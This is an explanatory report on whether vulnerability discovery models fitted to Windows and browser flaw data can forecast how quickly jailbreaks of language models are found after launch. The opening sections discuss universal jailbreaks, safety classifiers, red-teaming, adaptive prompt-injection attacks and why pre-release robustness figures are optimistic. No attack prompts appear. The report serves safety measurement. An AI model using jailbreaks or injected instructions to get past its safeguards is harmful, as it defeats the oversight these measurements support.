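# Can software vulnerability discovery models predict how fast jailbreaks are found after an AI model's launch?

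## Jailbreaks, software vulnerabilities and what a discovery model predicts

Companies that offer large language models train them, and build filters around them, to refuse certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or working code for breaking into a bank's computers. A jailbreak is a technique that gets the model to give that help anyway. People find jailbreaks before a model's launch, when the developer pays or invites them to look, and keep finding them afterwards. People also find security flaws in operating systems and browsers for months and years after release. Security researchers have fitted formulas, called vulnerability discovery models, to the dates of those finds. Each formula gives the cumulative number of flaws found by a given time after release. If people find jailbreaks in roughly the same pattern, a developer or regulator might be able to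 use these formulas to predict how fast jailbreaks will be found and to judge how far to trust robustness figures published before launch.

A narrow jailbreak works on a few requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a subject area and draws out detailed, specific harmful information, so that the user in effect has a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues worry about non-experts, who cannot check the answers and need help at every step of a long process. The exact threshold is a choice, though. Their testers had to get answers to all ten questions in a set. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI,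 a research non-profit in Berkeley, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. With the looser threshold, the "first universal jailbreak" of the same model comes sooner.

Much of the protection on current models comes from safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that read the request, or the answer as it appears, and block what they classify as dangerous. They block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about one of its most capable models, that it deliberately sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then gets answers only to requests in this "safety margin". The number of jailbreaks found is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own.

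Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find where its safeguards fail. Red-teamers may be company staff, contractors or officials. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, government testers describe posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that violate the developer's policies. Members of the public can take part through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

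The software counterpart of a jailbreak is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a program's security rules. The definition in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013), a study of web browsers, adds that the flaw comes from a human mistake in specifying, developing or configuring the software. A patch closes the flaw, often with a small correction to the code. For jailbreaks, the word covers a looser set of repairs. After the UK institute submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes to its products, to some with fixes to its policy enforcement, and to others with further training of its classifiers. Anthropic says software vulnerabilities are generally more straightforward to discover and patch than jailbreaks.

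A discovery curve plots the number of distinct flaws found so far against time since release. The data are usually monthly running totals for one release of a product, so the curve starts near zero and never falls. It may eventually flatten, which is called saturation, because few flaws remain or because few people are still looking, but the curve alone does not show which. A vulnerability discovery model fits a formula, such as the well-known S-shaped logistic curve, to the data and extends it forward, often to estimate how many flaws the product contains in total.

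Both the shape of a discovery curve and the vulnerability count behind it are less reliable than a smooth line suggests. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) includes curves for six successive releases of Google's Chrome browser. The curves differ visibly, so a formula that fits one release may not fit the next. The paper also notes that the National Vulnerability Database, the main American public register, lists flaws that vendors' own security bulletins do not class as vulnerabilities.

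### The count, the waiting time and the success rate

People who ask how robust a model is may mean any of three quantities: the count, N(t), of distinct flaws found by time t; the waiting time until someone finds the first serious flaw; or the success rate, which is the chance that a single attempt works.

These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose users find sixty jailbreaks in a model's first month and each unlocks one trivial request. The count is high, but nobody has found a serious jailbreak yet. Now suppose one person finds a universal jailbreak for another model on its second day, and nobody finds any others. The count stays at one for weeks, even though the safeguards failed on day two. The success rate across everyone's attempts that month might still be close to zero, because nearly everyone else tried things that did not work.

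The date of a model's first serious jailbreak depends on how "serious" is defined, and partly on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic has proposed a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use once known, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The gain over existing tools shrinks as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

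The success rate is the easiest of these quantities to measure, and the easiest to misread. Testers usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name misleads: the statistic is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer within some number of attempts, and not the share of attempts that work. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

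1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 392, the chance of at least one success is 98 per cent. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method scored 89 per cent and its rival 31 per cent. The higher score was based on the highest-rated of 392 answers to each request, while the lower score was based on a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

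Survival statistics describe waiting times, and *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps, applies them to jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker tries a sequence of strategies on a given harmful request, and let S be the position of the first one that succeeds. The survival function, Pr(S > s), is the chance that the first s strategies all fail. The discovery function, Pr(S ≤ s), is the chance that at least one of them has worked. The area under the discovery function, up to the limit of the test, is a single number that is larger when jailbreaks come earlier. The paper also calls the plot of this function a "discovery curve", but it shows a probability, whereas the software curve shows a running total. A related measure, the hazard, is the chance of a discovery in the next unit of time or effort, given none so far. If the hazard is constant at h per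 hour, the average wait is 1/h hours.

A pre-release estimate is a developer's or tester's statement, made before launch, of how well the safeguards resist attack, usually given as a success rate or the result of a search for jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work by Sharma and colleagues, reports that 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time against a model with classifiers and 86 per cent of the time without them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, more than 1,000 hours of testing before Fable 5's launch had produced no universal jailbreak. These estimates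 help a developer compare this year's safeguards with last year's, but none predicts when a jailbreak will be found.

A regulator needs to know roughly how much calendar time will pass before a jailbreak is found. The UK AI Security Institute describes strong safeguards as a way of creating an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious people being able to use it in practice. A business that builds a product on the model needs much the same estimate. The team that receives jailbreak reports also needs to know how many to expect, because it has to assess each new one and perhaps patch it.

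The institute's own tests come closer than most to measuring the time until a jailbreak is found. It tested two models, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model using a publicly known weakness, while the other took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. These figures are hours of expert work, so converting them into a date requires knowing how many people are trying and how skilled they are.

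### Why pre-release figures tend to be optimistic

The International AI Safety Report 2026 acknowledges that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in the world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. For jailbreaks, there are fairly specific reasons to expect these evaluations to be too optimistic.

A thousand-hour campaign is small, since six people can complete it in a month. If a thousand users of a newly launched model each spend one hour trying to break it, they match that total, possibly by the first evening.

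A success rate on a fixed set of attacks shows how the defence copes with attacks that somebody had already thought of. OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. The check against old jailbreaks is worth doing, but it mostly shows that earlier fixes still work. The reported rate can also understate how many requests the attacks in the set can break together. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring union coverage, the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack breaks. If one variant succeeds on 10 requests out of 100 and another on a different 10, the best single variant scores 10 per cent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 20 per cent.

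Testers are also a selected group, and the developer chooses the problems they work on. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, Xander Davies put the time to a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a time measured on the best-defended subject is a poor guide to the rest. Results also depend on the attacker's skill. FAR.AI's headline numbers in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* assume a low-effort attacker who uses the organisation's automated toolkit. For some models, adding real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

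Perhaps the most important reason is that attackers learn. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures this directly for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Averaged across the defences on one small model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time, while attacks tuned to the particular defence succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. On a second model the gap was smaller, 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks did badly against tuned ones, which succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. The numbers may not carry over to jailbreaks, but the mechanism should, since a launch gives every attacker the deployed system to practise on.

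Some effects work in the opposite direction. Automatic graders sometimes count a harmless or nonsensical answer as a success, which inflates the rate. Developers also adapt after launch by retraining and by watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. Anthropic gave this as one reason why a public test with frozen classifiers was easier on attackers than real use would be. These effects make the size of the correction harder to estimate, but they seem unlikely to reverse it for a short campaign by a small group, because effort can grow so much at launch.

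A search that finds no universal jailbreak puts only an upper limit on the discovery rate. If skilled people needed 100 hours on average to find one, a 1,000-hour campaign would almost never find nothing, so an unsuccessful campaign is strong evidence against a rate that high. If they needed 10,000 hours on average, the same campaign would find nothing about nine times in ten. Lower rates therefore remain possible, including some that would produce a universal jailbreak within days once the public starts looking.

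Testers who find no universal jailbreak tend to caution that one may still exist. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, but added that this was "not a certificate of safety". Anthropic, whose testers had also found none for Fable 5, wrote that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. Past testing supports this expectation, since the UK institute reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined.

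### Calendar time against effort

If 10 people search one system for a month and find ten flaws, and 1,000 people search another for a month and also find ten, the two discovery curves could be identical when plotted against calendar time. But each flaw took one person-month to find in the first system and 100 in the second, so the second is a hundred times harder to break.

The difference matters when the number of people searching changes. If 1,000 people search each system in the following month and the rates per person hold, they will find about a thousand new flaws in the first and about ten in the second. A forecast based only on the calendar curves would have been ten for both. The rates would not hold exactly, because many people would find the same flaws and the easy flaws would be found first. The number of distinct flaws would therefore rise more slowly than the effort.

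*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of new discoveries as falling with a power of time, R = C·t^(−α), or of the number of attempts, R = K·n^(−α), where C and K are constants and a larger α means a faster decline. Integrating R over the search gives the expected number of flaws found. The decline has a fat tail, so some flaws turn up only after a very long search. Time and attempts are interchangeable in the formula only if the rate of attempts is constant. That rate jumps at launch, perhaps by orders of magnitude, so a calendar-time curve from before launch cannot simply be extended past it.

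The obvious remedy is to measure effort directly, but this is difficult. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants in their bounty spent about 4,720 hours, with a wide 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Those hours were spread over two months, whereas participants in a later public challenge by Anthropic spent an estimated 3,700 hours in a single week. The challenge was several times as intense per week, although the total hours were similar. The hours needed also depend on skill. The UK institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack.

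The practical question for operating systems, browsers, bounties and language models is therefore how well a discovery curve, with a rough estimate of the effort that will follow a launch, can predict when the first serious jailbreak will appear. A second question is how far to lower the robustness figure that the developer published before launch.

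## The logistic curve fitted to Windows and Red Hat Linux

Much of the later work on discovery curves builds on or disputes a logistic formula from Colorado State University. *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (Alhazmi and Malaiya, 2005) compared it with four other models on the same data, which nobody had done before. The paper covered three operating systems at different stages of their life cycles. Windows 95, released in August 1995, had 50 known vulnerabilities and few remaining users. Windows XP, released in October 2001, had 88 and was probably near its peak popularity. Red Hat Linux 6.2, an open-source server system released in March 2000, had 118.

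The data behind these curves are rough. Alhazmi and Malaiya extracted the entries by hand from public databases, which list only published flaws. Finders sometimes report flaws in batches, so the recorded date can be far from the date of discovery. Malaiya's lecture slides, *Quantitative Security* (2020), give the example of Windows NT, where 51 of 258 vulnerabilities fall in December, compared with the 21 or 22 expected from an even spread. A running total smooths out most of this unevenness, but it also makes fits harder to test.

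### Growing attention and a shrinking pool

Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (2005), divide the discovery of an operating system's flaws into three phases. In the first, few people use the system, and those looking for flaws are still learning how it works. In the second, wider adoption makes finding a flaw more rewarding, and discoveries arrive at a fairly steady rate. In the third, a newer version draws users and searchers away, and fewer flaws remain to find. The running total of flaws found bends upwards in the first phase, rises in a nearly straight line in the second and flattens in the third. Windows XP showed almost none of the first phase, which they attribute to its fast adoption. A language model that millions of people can use on its first day would presumably follow a curve more like XP's.

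Let Ω(t) be the running total at time t, the quantity called N(t) above. The logistic model sets the discovery rate to

dΩ/dt = A·Ω·(B − Ω)

The factor AΩ represents the growing attention a product receives as the market adopts it. The factor (B − Ω) is the number of flaws still to be found, which falls with each discovery. A scales the rate of discovery, and B is the limit that Ω, the total number of flaws found, approaches.

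To solve the equation, put everything containing Ω on one side:

dΩ / [Ω(B − Ω)] = A dt

The left-hand fraction splits into (1/B)·[1/Ω + 1/(B − Ω)]. Integrating both sides and multiplying by B gives

ln[Ω / (B − Ω)] = ABt + constant

Taking exponentials, solving for Ω and writing the constant in terms of a new number, C, gives the S-shaped curve:

Ω(t) = B / (BC·e^(−ABt) + 1)

As t grows, the exponential term approaches zero and Ω approaches B. At t = 0 the formula gives B/(BC + 1), so C equals 1/Ω(0) − 1/B. A large C gives a low starting value and a long period of slow early growth.

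The discovery rate is A times the product of Ω and B − Ω. These two numbers always add up to B, so their product is largest when they are equal, and discovery peaks when half of B has been found. The peak rate is AB²/4. Setting Ω to B/2 in the solution gives the time of the peak, t = ln(BC)/(AB).

The equation represents attention only through Ω, the number of flaws already found, as if discoveries brought more discoveries. It contains no measure of users or searchers. If Ω is zero, the discovery rate is zero and stays zero. The fitted curve therefore has to start from a fraction of a flaw at release, and it cannot give a waiting time until the first discovery, such as a model's first jailbreak.

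The definition of B also varies between papers. Alhazmi and Malaiya describe it as the number of vulnerabilities that people will eventually find, while Alhazmi and colleagues call it the total number of vulnerabilities. These numbers differ if people stop looking before they have found every flaw.

Alhazmi and Malaiya had also built a version that uses effort in place of calendar time. It estimates effort by multiplying the number of internet users in each month by the system's market share and adding up the months. The number of flaws found is then B(1 − e^(−λE)), where B is the eventual total, E is accumulated usage and λ is a constant. For Windows 98, Malaiya's slides give B as 37 and λ as 0.000505 per million user-months, so half the flaws were found after about 1.4 billion user-months. Plotted against usage, the curve is steepest at the beginning, and any S shape in calendar time comes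 from usage rising and falling. They left this version out of the comparison because it was not based on calendar time, and they say that usage data can be very hard to collect. Usage is also only a proxy for hours spent searching for flaws.

### The four rivals

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, had borrowed an argument from thermodynamics to propose that the discovery rate falls in inverse proportion to time. The rate is k/(γt), where k is a constant and γ (gamma) allows for users hitting fewer failures than a developer's testers. The running total is (k/γ)·ln(Ct), where C is a constant of integration. It is undefined at t = 0 and negative while Ct is below 1.

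Eric Rescorla had tried two formulas to find out whether finding flaws uses them up. In the linear one, the rate of discovery changes by the same amount each month, St + K, so the total is St²/2 + Kt, which grows ever faster without limit if the slope S is positive. In the exponential one, the rate falls by the same proportion each month, and the total, N(1 − e^(−λt)), levels off at N, the supposed number of flaws in the system.

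The fifth formula comes from John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto, who devised it for ordinary software faults. It gives the total at time t as β₀·ln(1 + β₁t), with both constants fitted to the data. Like Anderson's formula, it grows forever at a falling rate, but it starts at zero. Over a short period it can be almost indistinguishable from the exponential formula, even though the exponential formula has a ceiling.

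Alhazmi and Malaiya point out that all four competing models assume a steady level of testing effort. Only Rescorla's linear formula allows the discovery rate to rise, and none of the four allows it to rise and then fall.

### Scoring the fits

The first test, chi-square, adds up (o − e)²/e over all months, where o is the observed total of flaws and e is the total the formula expects. An error of five flaws adds about 0.6 when the expected total is 40 but 12.5 when it is 2, so errors early in the curve weigh heavily. The P-value is the chance of a sum at least this large if the formula is right. Alhazmi and Malaiya rejected any fit with a P-value below 0.05.

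The second was the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which they computed as T·ln(RSS) + 2M. T is the number of months, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and M is the number of constants fitted, which is three for the logistic curve and two for each rival. A lower score is better, and scores are comparable only within one data set. The extra constant adds 2 points to the logistic curve's score, which is trivial compared with the gaps between the models' scores. The table gives the AIC scores they reported, with "rejected" for fits that failed the chi-square test.

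| Formula | Windows 95 | Red Hat Linux 6.2 | Windows XP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 639 | 430 | 273 |
| Rescorla, linear | 845, rejected | 470 | 249 |
| Rescorla, exponential | 855, rejected | 470 | 285 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 848, rejected | 470 | 284 |
| Anderson | 947, rejected | 573, rejected | 373, rejected |

Windows 95 had reached the end of its life cycle, and its cumulative flaw count follows a clear S-shaped curve. The logistic curve was off by about 2 flaws in a typical month, while the best of the other formulas was off by more than 5. Those other formulas could fit little more than a nearly straight line to the S-shaped data. With the published constants, Rescorla's linear formula ends at about 63 flaws, when the true count was 50.

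Red Hat's curve is less strongly S-shaped, so every formula except Anderson's passed, with the logistic 40 points ahead. The Windows XP data were close to a straight line, and Rescorla's linear formula beat the logistic by 24 points. The exponential and Musa–Okumoto formulas also fitted Windows XP well. Anderson's formula failed on all three systems and gave negative counts at the start of the Windows 95 data.

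The P-values are less trustworthy than the ranking. For Windows 95, the logistic curve had a chi-square of 48 and a P-value of 0.999999. With about 105 monthly points, a correct formula and independent scatter would give a chi-square of around 100, so 48 is suspiciously low. The likely reason is that the test requires independent points, while consecutive running totals count nearly all the same flaws. Rescorla fitted rates instead of running totals and found a significant fit on only one system of four. The Windows 95 data are clearly S-shaped even without the test, but a P-value close to 1 is little reassurance about XP, where formulas that predict very different futures all had P-values above 0.9.

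### The Windows 95 curve in numbers

Alhazmi and Malaiya's constants for Windows 95 are A = 0.002, B = 49.15 and C = 1.41, with time in months. The curve starts at 49.15/(49.15 × 1.41 + 1), or about 0.7 of a flaw. The discovery rate at release is about 0.07 flaws a month, or about one every fifteen months.

The discovery rate peaks at 0.002 × 49.15²/4, or about 1.2 flaws a month. The peak comes ln(49.15 × 1.41)/(0.002 × 49.15) = 43 months after release, in March 1999. The nearly straight middle of a logistic curve lasts 2.63/(AB), here about 27 months, from early 1998 to the spring of 2000. Over that period, the total rises from about 10 flaws to about 39.

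The printed value of A has only one significant digit, so rounding could shift these results. Alhazmi and colleagues give more precise constants for the same system (A = 0.001938, B = 49.5, C = 1.17), which put the peak at 1.19 flaws a month in month 42. Dating the peak to early 1999 seems safe.

That date fits badly with the reasoning behind the equation. Microsoft released Windows 98 in June 1998, so attention should already have been leaving Windows 95 when discovery peaked. Alhazmi and colleagues explain that the two systems shared a good deal of code, and that people examining Windows 98 probably found many of the later Windows 95 flaws. Kim's 2007 master's thesis from the same university, *Vulnerability Discovery in Multiple Version Software Systems*, makes shared code its main criticism of single-version curves. The amount of shared code varies widely. According to Malaiya's slides,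 it was 20 per cent between two successive versions of the Apache web server and 84 per cent between two of the MySQL database. A logistic curve can therefore fit the Windows 95 history closely even though the equation leaves out a probable cause of many later discoveries.

### Fitting the past and forecasting

The predicted total for Windows 95 is 49.15, slightly below the 50 flaws that people had already found. The curve had been almost flat for years by the end of the data, so its predicted total is essentially a count of the known flaws. Malaiya's slides, fifteen years later, list 46. The total held steady apart from a change in the records, but extending the last few years of the 2005 plot in a straight line would have predicted that too.

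A useful forecast would have had to come much earlier, when the data barely constrain the ceiling. While Ω is small compared with B, the factor (B − Ω) barely changes, so the logistic curve is nearly an exponential with growth rate AB. Any pair of A and B with the same product gives nearly the same early curve. If Windows 95 had twice the ceiling (98 flaws), half the A and the same start, the curve would reach 6.9 flaws after 24 months, compared with 6.5 on the original. Flaws come in whole numbers and in batches, so nobody could have told the two curves apart. Even at month 43, when discovery peaks on the original curve, the totals are only 24 on the original and 32 on the doubled one. A forecast of jailbreaks in the first weeks after a launch would have the same problem.

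For Windows XP, the formulas that passed the test can be run forward from the published constants to April 2014, twelve and a half years after release. By then the logistic curve has levelled off at 107 flaws. The exponential and Musa–Okumoto formulas each give about 290, and Rescorla's linear formula gives about 405. All four fall short of the 728 known vulnerabilities that Malaiya's slides list for XP, and the logistic curve, which did best overall in the comparison, is the furthest off. Computerworld's *Windows XP and Firefox browser amass worst vulnerability record* reports that the security firm Sourcefire counted 453 rated high or critical alone.

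Other ceilings from the same period were also too low for systems still in wide use. Alhazmi and colleagues fitted XP with a ceiling of 88, the number of flaws already known. Their ceiling for Windows 2000 was 164, although 170 flaws had been found by then, and Malaiya later listed 508. Alhazmi and colleagues had hoped that vulnerability density, the number of known flaws per thousand lines of code, would help estimate the ceiling, since similar systems should have similar densities. At the density of Windows 95, XP's 40 million lines would hold about 130 flaws, less than a fifth of XP's later count.

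The exponential formula also has a ceiling, N, and its fitted values are even stranger. Alhazmi and Malaiya's tables give N as about 5,629 for Windows 95, Red Hat Linux and Windows XP. Three systems of different sizes and ages are very unlikely to contain the same number of flaws. The data were probably too close to a straight line to constrain N, so the fitting software stayed near its starting value.

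Saturation can also be temporary. Malaiya's slides include a logistic fit to Windows 98 data from January 1999 to September 2002, with a ceiling of 37.7 vulnerabilities and a chi-square of 7.4, far below the rejection threshold of 60.5. By the time Alhazmi and colleagues did their study, the known total was 66. They attribute most of the late finds to the release of Windows XP, which led people to search code that the two systems shared. The later list has 84. Discoveries had paused in 2002, and no statistic calculated from those months could have shown that they would resume.

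The S shape has held up reasonably well. In *The sigmoidal growth of operating system security vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen (2015) confirmed it for 69 Microsoft and Red Hat products, though they found its connection to software reliability ambiguous. The logistic form is more doubtful because it assumes that the discovery rate falls in the same way it rose. Real histories need not be so symmetrical, so Joh and Malaiya tried asymmetrical curves on eight systems in *Modeling Skewness in Vulnerability Discovery*. Estimates of the total number of flaws remain unstable even with far more data. In the recent paper *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software*, Singh, Bhatt and colleagues estimated 456 flaws for Windows XP when they modelled it alone and 5,022 when they modelled it together with its successor, Vista.

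Colorado State University (2006) announced the logistic model as a way to predict vulnerabilities, so that developers could plan how many patches they would need and when. Alhazmi and Malaiya, who developed the model, had been more cautious, writing that a model that fits well will not necessarily predict well. They reported from parallel work that predictions improved as data accumulated and when earlier systems were used to limit the constants. They also noted that the models treat every vulnerability alike, however severe, which more data would not fix. Movahedi, Cukier and Gashi (2019) repeat the warning about fit and prediction in *Vulnerability Prediction Capability*. According to *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, researchers normally tested a new model only for fit, on data they chose themselves. The logistic curve had at least been tested on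 several kinds of software, but a fairer test would fit each formula to the early months of a product's life and score it on the months that followed, as later studies of browsers did.

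## Eight models tested on 30 browser releases

Viet Hung Nguyen and Fabio Massacci, at the University of Trento, ran the forecasting test that the operating-system studies lacked. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* tests eight models developed by other researchers on 30 major browser releases: 12 of Chrome, eight of Firefox, and five each of Internet Explorer and Safari. The records run to mid-2012.

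Alhazmi and Malaiya had compared five of the formulas on Windows and Red Hat Linux. The other three are a straight line, a Weibull-based curve that can be S-shaped without being symmetrical, and a "folded" curve for products whose flaws people start finding straight away. With the straight line, the total grows by the same number every month, whereas Rescorla's linear formula gives a total that curves.

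*Empirical Methods for Evaluating Vulnerability Models*, Nguyen's 2014 doctoral thesis, explains why a new test was necessary. Researchers had usually fitted a formula once, to the data then available, and whether it fitted well could depend on the date. The logistic curve fitted Windows 2000 with a P-value of 0.44 in one study and 0.05 in a later one. A few researchers had claimed to measure prediction, but they scored their curves at dates inside the data used for fitting, which doesn't test how well a curve predicts later data.

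### A new fit every month

Nguyen and Massacci kept a monthly running total of flaws for each release. They fitted every formula to the first six months, then to the first seven, and so on to the end of the record. Internet Explorer 4, released in September 1997, had been out for 182 months by July 2012, so it supplied 177 samples for each way of counting its flaws. All the browsers together supplied 4,063 samples, and fitting eight formulas to each sample gave 32,504 curves.

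A fit was good if its chi-square test gave a P-value of 0.80 or more, a failure if the value was below 0.05, and inconclusive otherwise. Earlier researchers had mostly treated everything above 0.05 as a success. A formula's quality at a given age is the share of its fits that were good plus half the share that were inconclusive, and the pass mark is 0.5. In a worked example with 3,895 logistic fits, 1,526 were good and 1,463 inconclusive, which gives a quality of 0.58. Quality would be 0.77 if inconclusive fits counted in full and 0.39, below the pass mark, if they counted for nothing.

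The 0.80 threshold is fairly arbitrary because it comes from a convention about statistical power, which is a different quantity from a P-value. The test also has the same weakness as it did for Windows 95, since successive running totals are not independent. The scores are probably more useful for ranking the formulas than for judging any one of them.

To score a forecast, Nguyen and Massacci fitted a curve at a given month, froze its constants and tested it against the record as it stood in each later month. They then averaged the quality scores over the next 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Each test covers the release's history from the beginning, which considerably helps the scores of short forecasts. For example, a curve fitted at month 12 and scored at month 15 is tested on 15 monthly totals, 12 of which were used to fit it.

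### Which formulas passed

Anderson's formula and Rescorla's linear formula stayed below the pass mark, and Nguyen and Massacci rejected both. In Nguyen's thesis, the chi-square test rejected 73 per cent of Anderson's curves and 53 per cent of Rescorla's, compared with 23 per cent of the logistic curves.

The other six formulas fitted acceptably in a release's first 12 months. From month 13 to month 36, the three curves that can bend into an S (the logistic, Weibull and folded curves) fitted best. The scores for the straight line and the Musa–Okumoto formula fell towards the pass mark, and Rescorla's exponential formula was mostly below it after month 15. From about month 48, no model passed.

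Forecasts were harder. The table shows which formulas did well enough, by the age of the release when the curve was fitted.

| Age at fitting | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 months | Straight line best, logistic also passes | Only the straight line passes | None clearly passes, straight line closest |
| 12–24 months | Logistic best | Straight line passes, S-shaped curves join it from about month 18 | Logistic passes from about month 18 |
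| 24–36 months | S-shaped curves pass | S-shaped curves pass | S-shaped curves pass, logistic best |

No formula could forecast 24 months ahead, whatever the release's age. Nguyen and Massacci recommend the straight line for a release's first 12 months and the logistic curve from month 13 to month 36. The journal version, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), gives the same advice for the early months. For forecasts a year ahead from a young release, though, the straight line scored only about level with the pass mark, and the other formulas did worse.

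Nguyen and Massacci attribute the linear model's success to vulnerabilities being found at a nearly constant rate in young browsers. Having only two constants to estimate, and no ceiling to get wrong, also helps the model. Most of the newer browser releases lasted less than a year, so a newer one had usually replaced them before the logistic curve's forecasts became more accurate than the line's. Nguyen and Massacci are fairly confident of their findings for browsers but warn that other kinds of software, such as operating systems, need their own tests.

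### Firefox 3.0 at month 30 and at month 6

One of their fits shows why the logistic curve needs so much data. For the first 30 months of Firefox 3.0, the constants were A = 0.001, B = 183 and C = 0.078, and the fit was very good, with a P-value of 0.993. At release the curve stands at

183 / (183 × 0.078 + 1) ≈ 12 flaws

The Windows 95 curve began at less than one. The Firefox 3.0 curve probably starts higher because the browser inherited a lot of code that people had already been studying for years. Discovery peaks at AB²/4 = 0.001 × 183² / 4, or about 8.4 flaws a month. The peak comes at ln(BC)/(AB) = ln(14.3)/0.183, or roughly month 15. By month 30 the curve has reached 173 of its 183 flaws. A has only one significant digit, so the height and date of the peak could both be fairly inaccurate.

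At month 6 the same curve stands at about 32 flaws and is still getting steeper. With different values of A and C, a second curve with twice the ceiling, 366, can also start at 12 and reach 32 at month 6. It stays within a fifth of a flaw of the first curve for the whole six months. A third curve with a ceiling of 100 stays within half a flaw of the first. As with Windows 95, nobody could have used the early data to choose among the three ceilings.

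The choice of ceiling, B, makes a large difference later. The curves with ceilings of 183 and 366 reach 71 and 77 flaws at month 12, 120 and 157 at month 18, and 173 and 313 at month 30. A fit at month 6 would have shown that discoveries were speeding up but given almost no information about B. The data begin to constrain B only once the curve starts to flatten, which for Firefox 3.0 is after month 15. This agrees well with the overall browser results, in which S-shaped curves became adequate for six-month forecasts at about month 18.

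The straight line would not have predicted this release well either. Drawn through the logistic curve's values at release and at month 6, it gives 52 flaws at month 12, while the curve gives 71. The line did well on average across many releases, but it will predict too few flaws for any release whose discovery rate is still rising.

Alhazmi and Malaiya had hoped to use earlier systems to limit the constants, but the Firefox fits give little support for that. At month 30, the fitted ceiling was 117 for Firefox 1.0, 235 for Firefox 2.0 and 183 for Firefox 3.0. The test rejected the Firefox 1.0 fit and was inconclusive on Firefox 2.0. Nguyen comments that the constants differ so widely that one version's values would rarely fit another well.

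### One flaw, three records

All of these curves depend on what counts as one flaw. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, covered a memory-handling flaw in Firefox 13 in one security advisory. Its bug tracker has three entries for the same flaw, and the National Vulnerability Database has another three, so the flaw adds either one or three to the curve, depending on the source. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, an earlier paper by Nguyen and Massacci, illustrates the problem with a set of Firefox flaws that counts as six by advisories, ten by database entries and fourteen by bug reports. Researchers would likewise have to decide whether small variations on one jailbreak count as one or several.

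Nguyen and Massacci built up to five vulnerability counts for each release, depending on which records the vendor made available, and did not try to settle which was right. The first counted every database entry that named the release. The second counted only the entries that linked to a vendor's bug report, and the third only those that linked to a vendor's advisory. The fourth counted the vendor's bug reports that a database entry pointed to, and the fifth counted those that an advisory pointed to.

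The ranking of the formulas depended on what Nguyen counted, so two teams studying the same browsers could have recommended different formulas without either making a mistake. When he counted plain database entries, the folded curve had the highest share of good fits, 55 per cent, and the test rejected 45 per cent of the straight lines. When he counted bug reports linked to those entries, the test rejected half of the folded curves, and the straight line came second with 41 per cent good fits.

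The logistic curve was much less sensitive to the choice of count, with the test rejecting between 10 and 27 per cent of its fits across the five. This consistency is better evidence for the curve than any single P-value. Anderson's formula did badly under all five counts. In the earlier paper, Nguyen and Massacci found that database entries backed by a vendor's advisory gave the most stable results.

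### Flaws that span several versions

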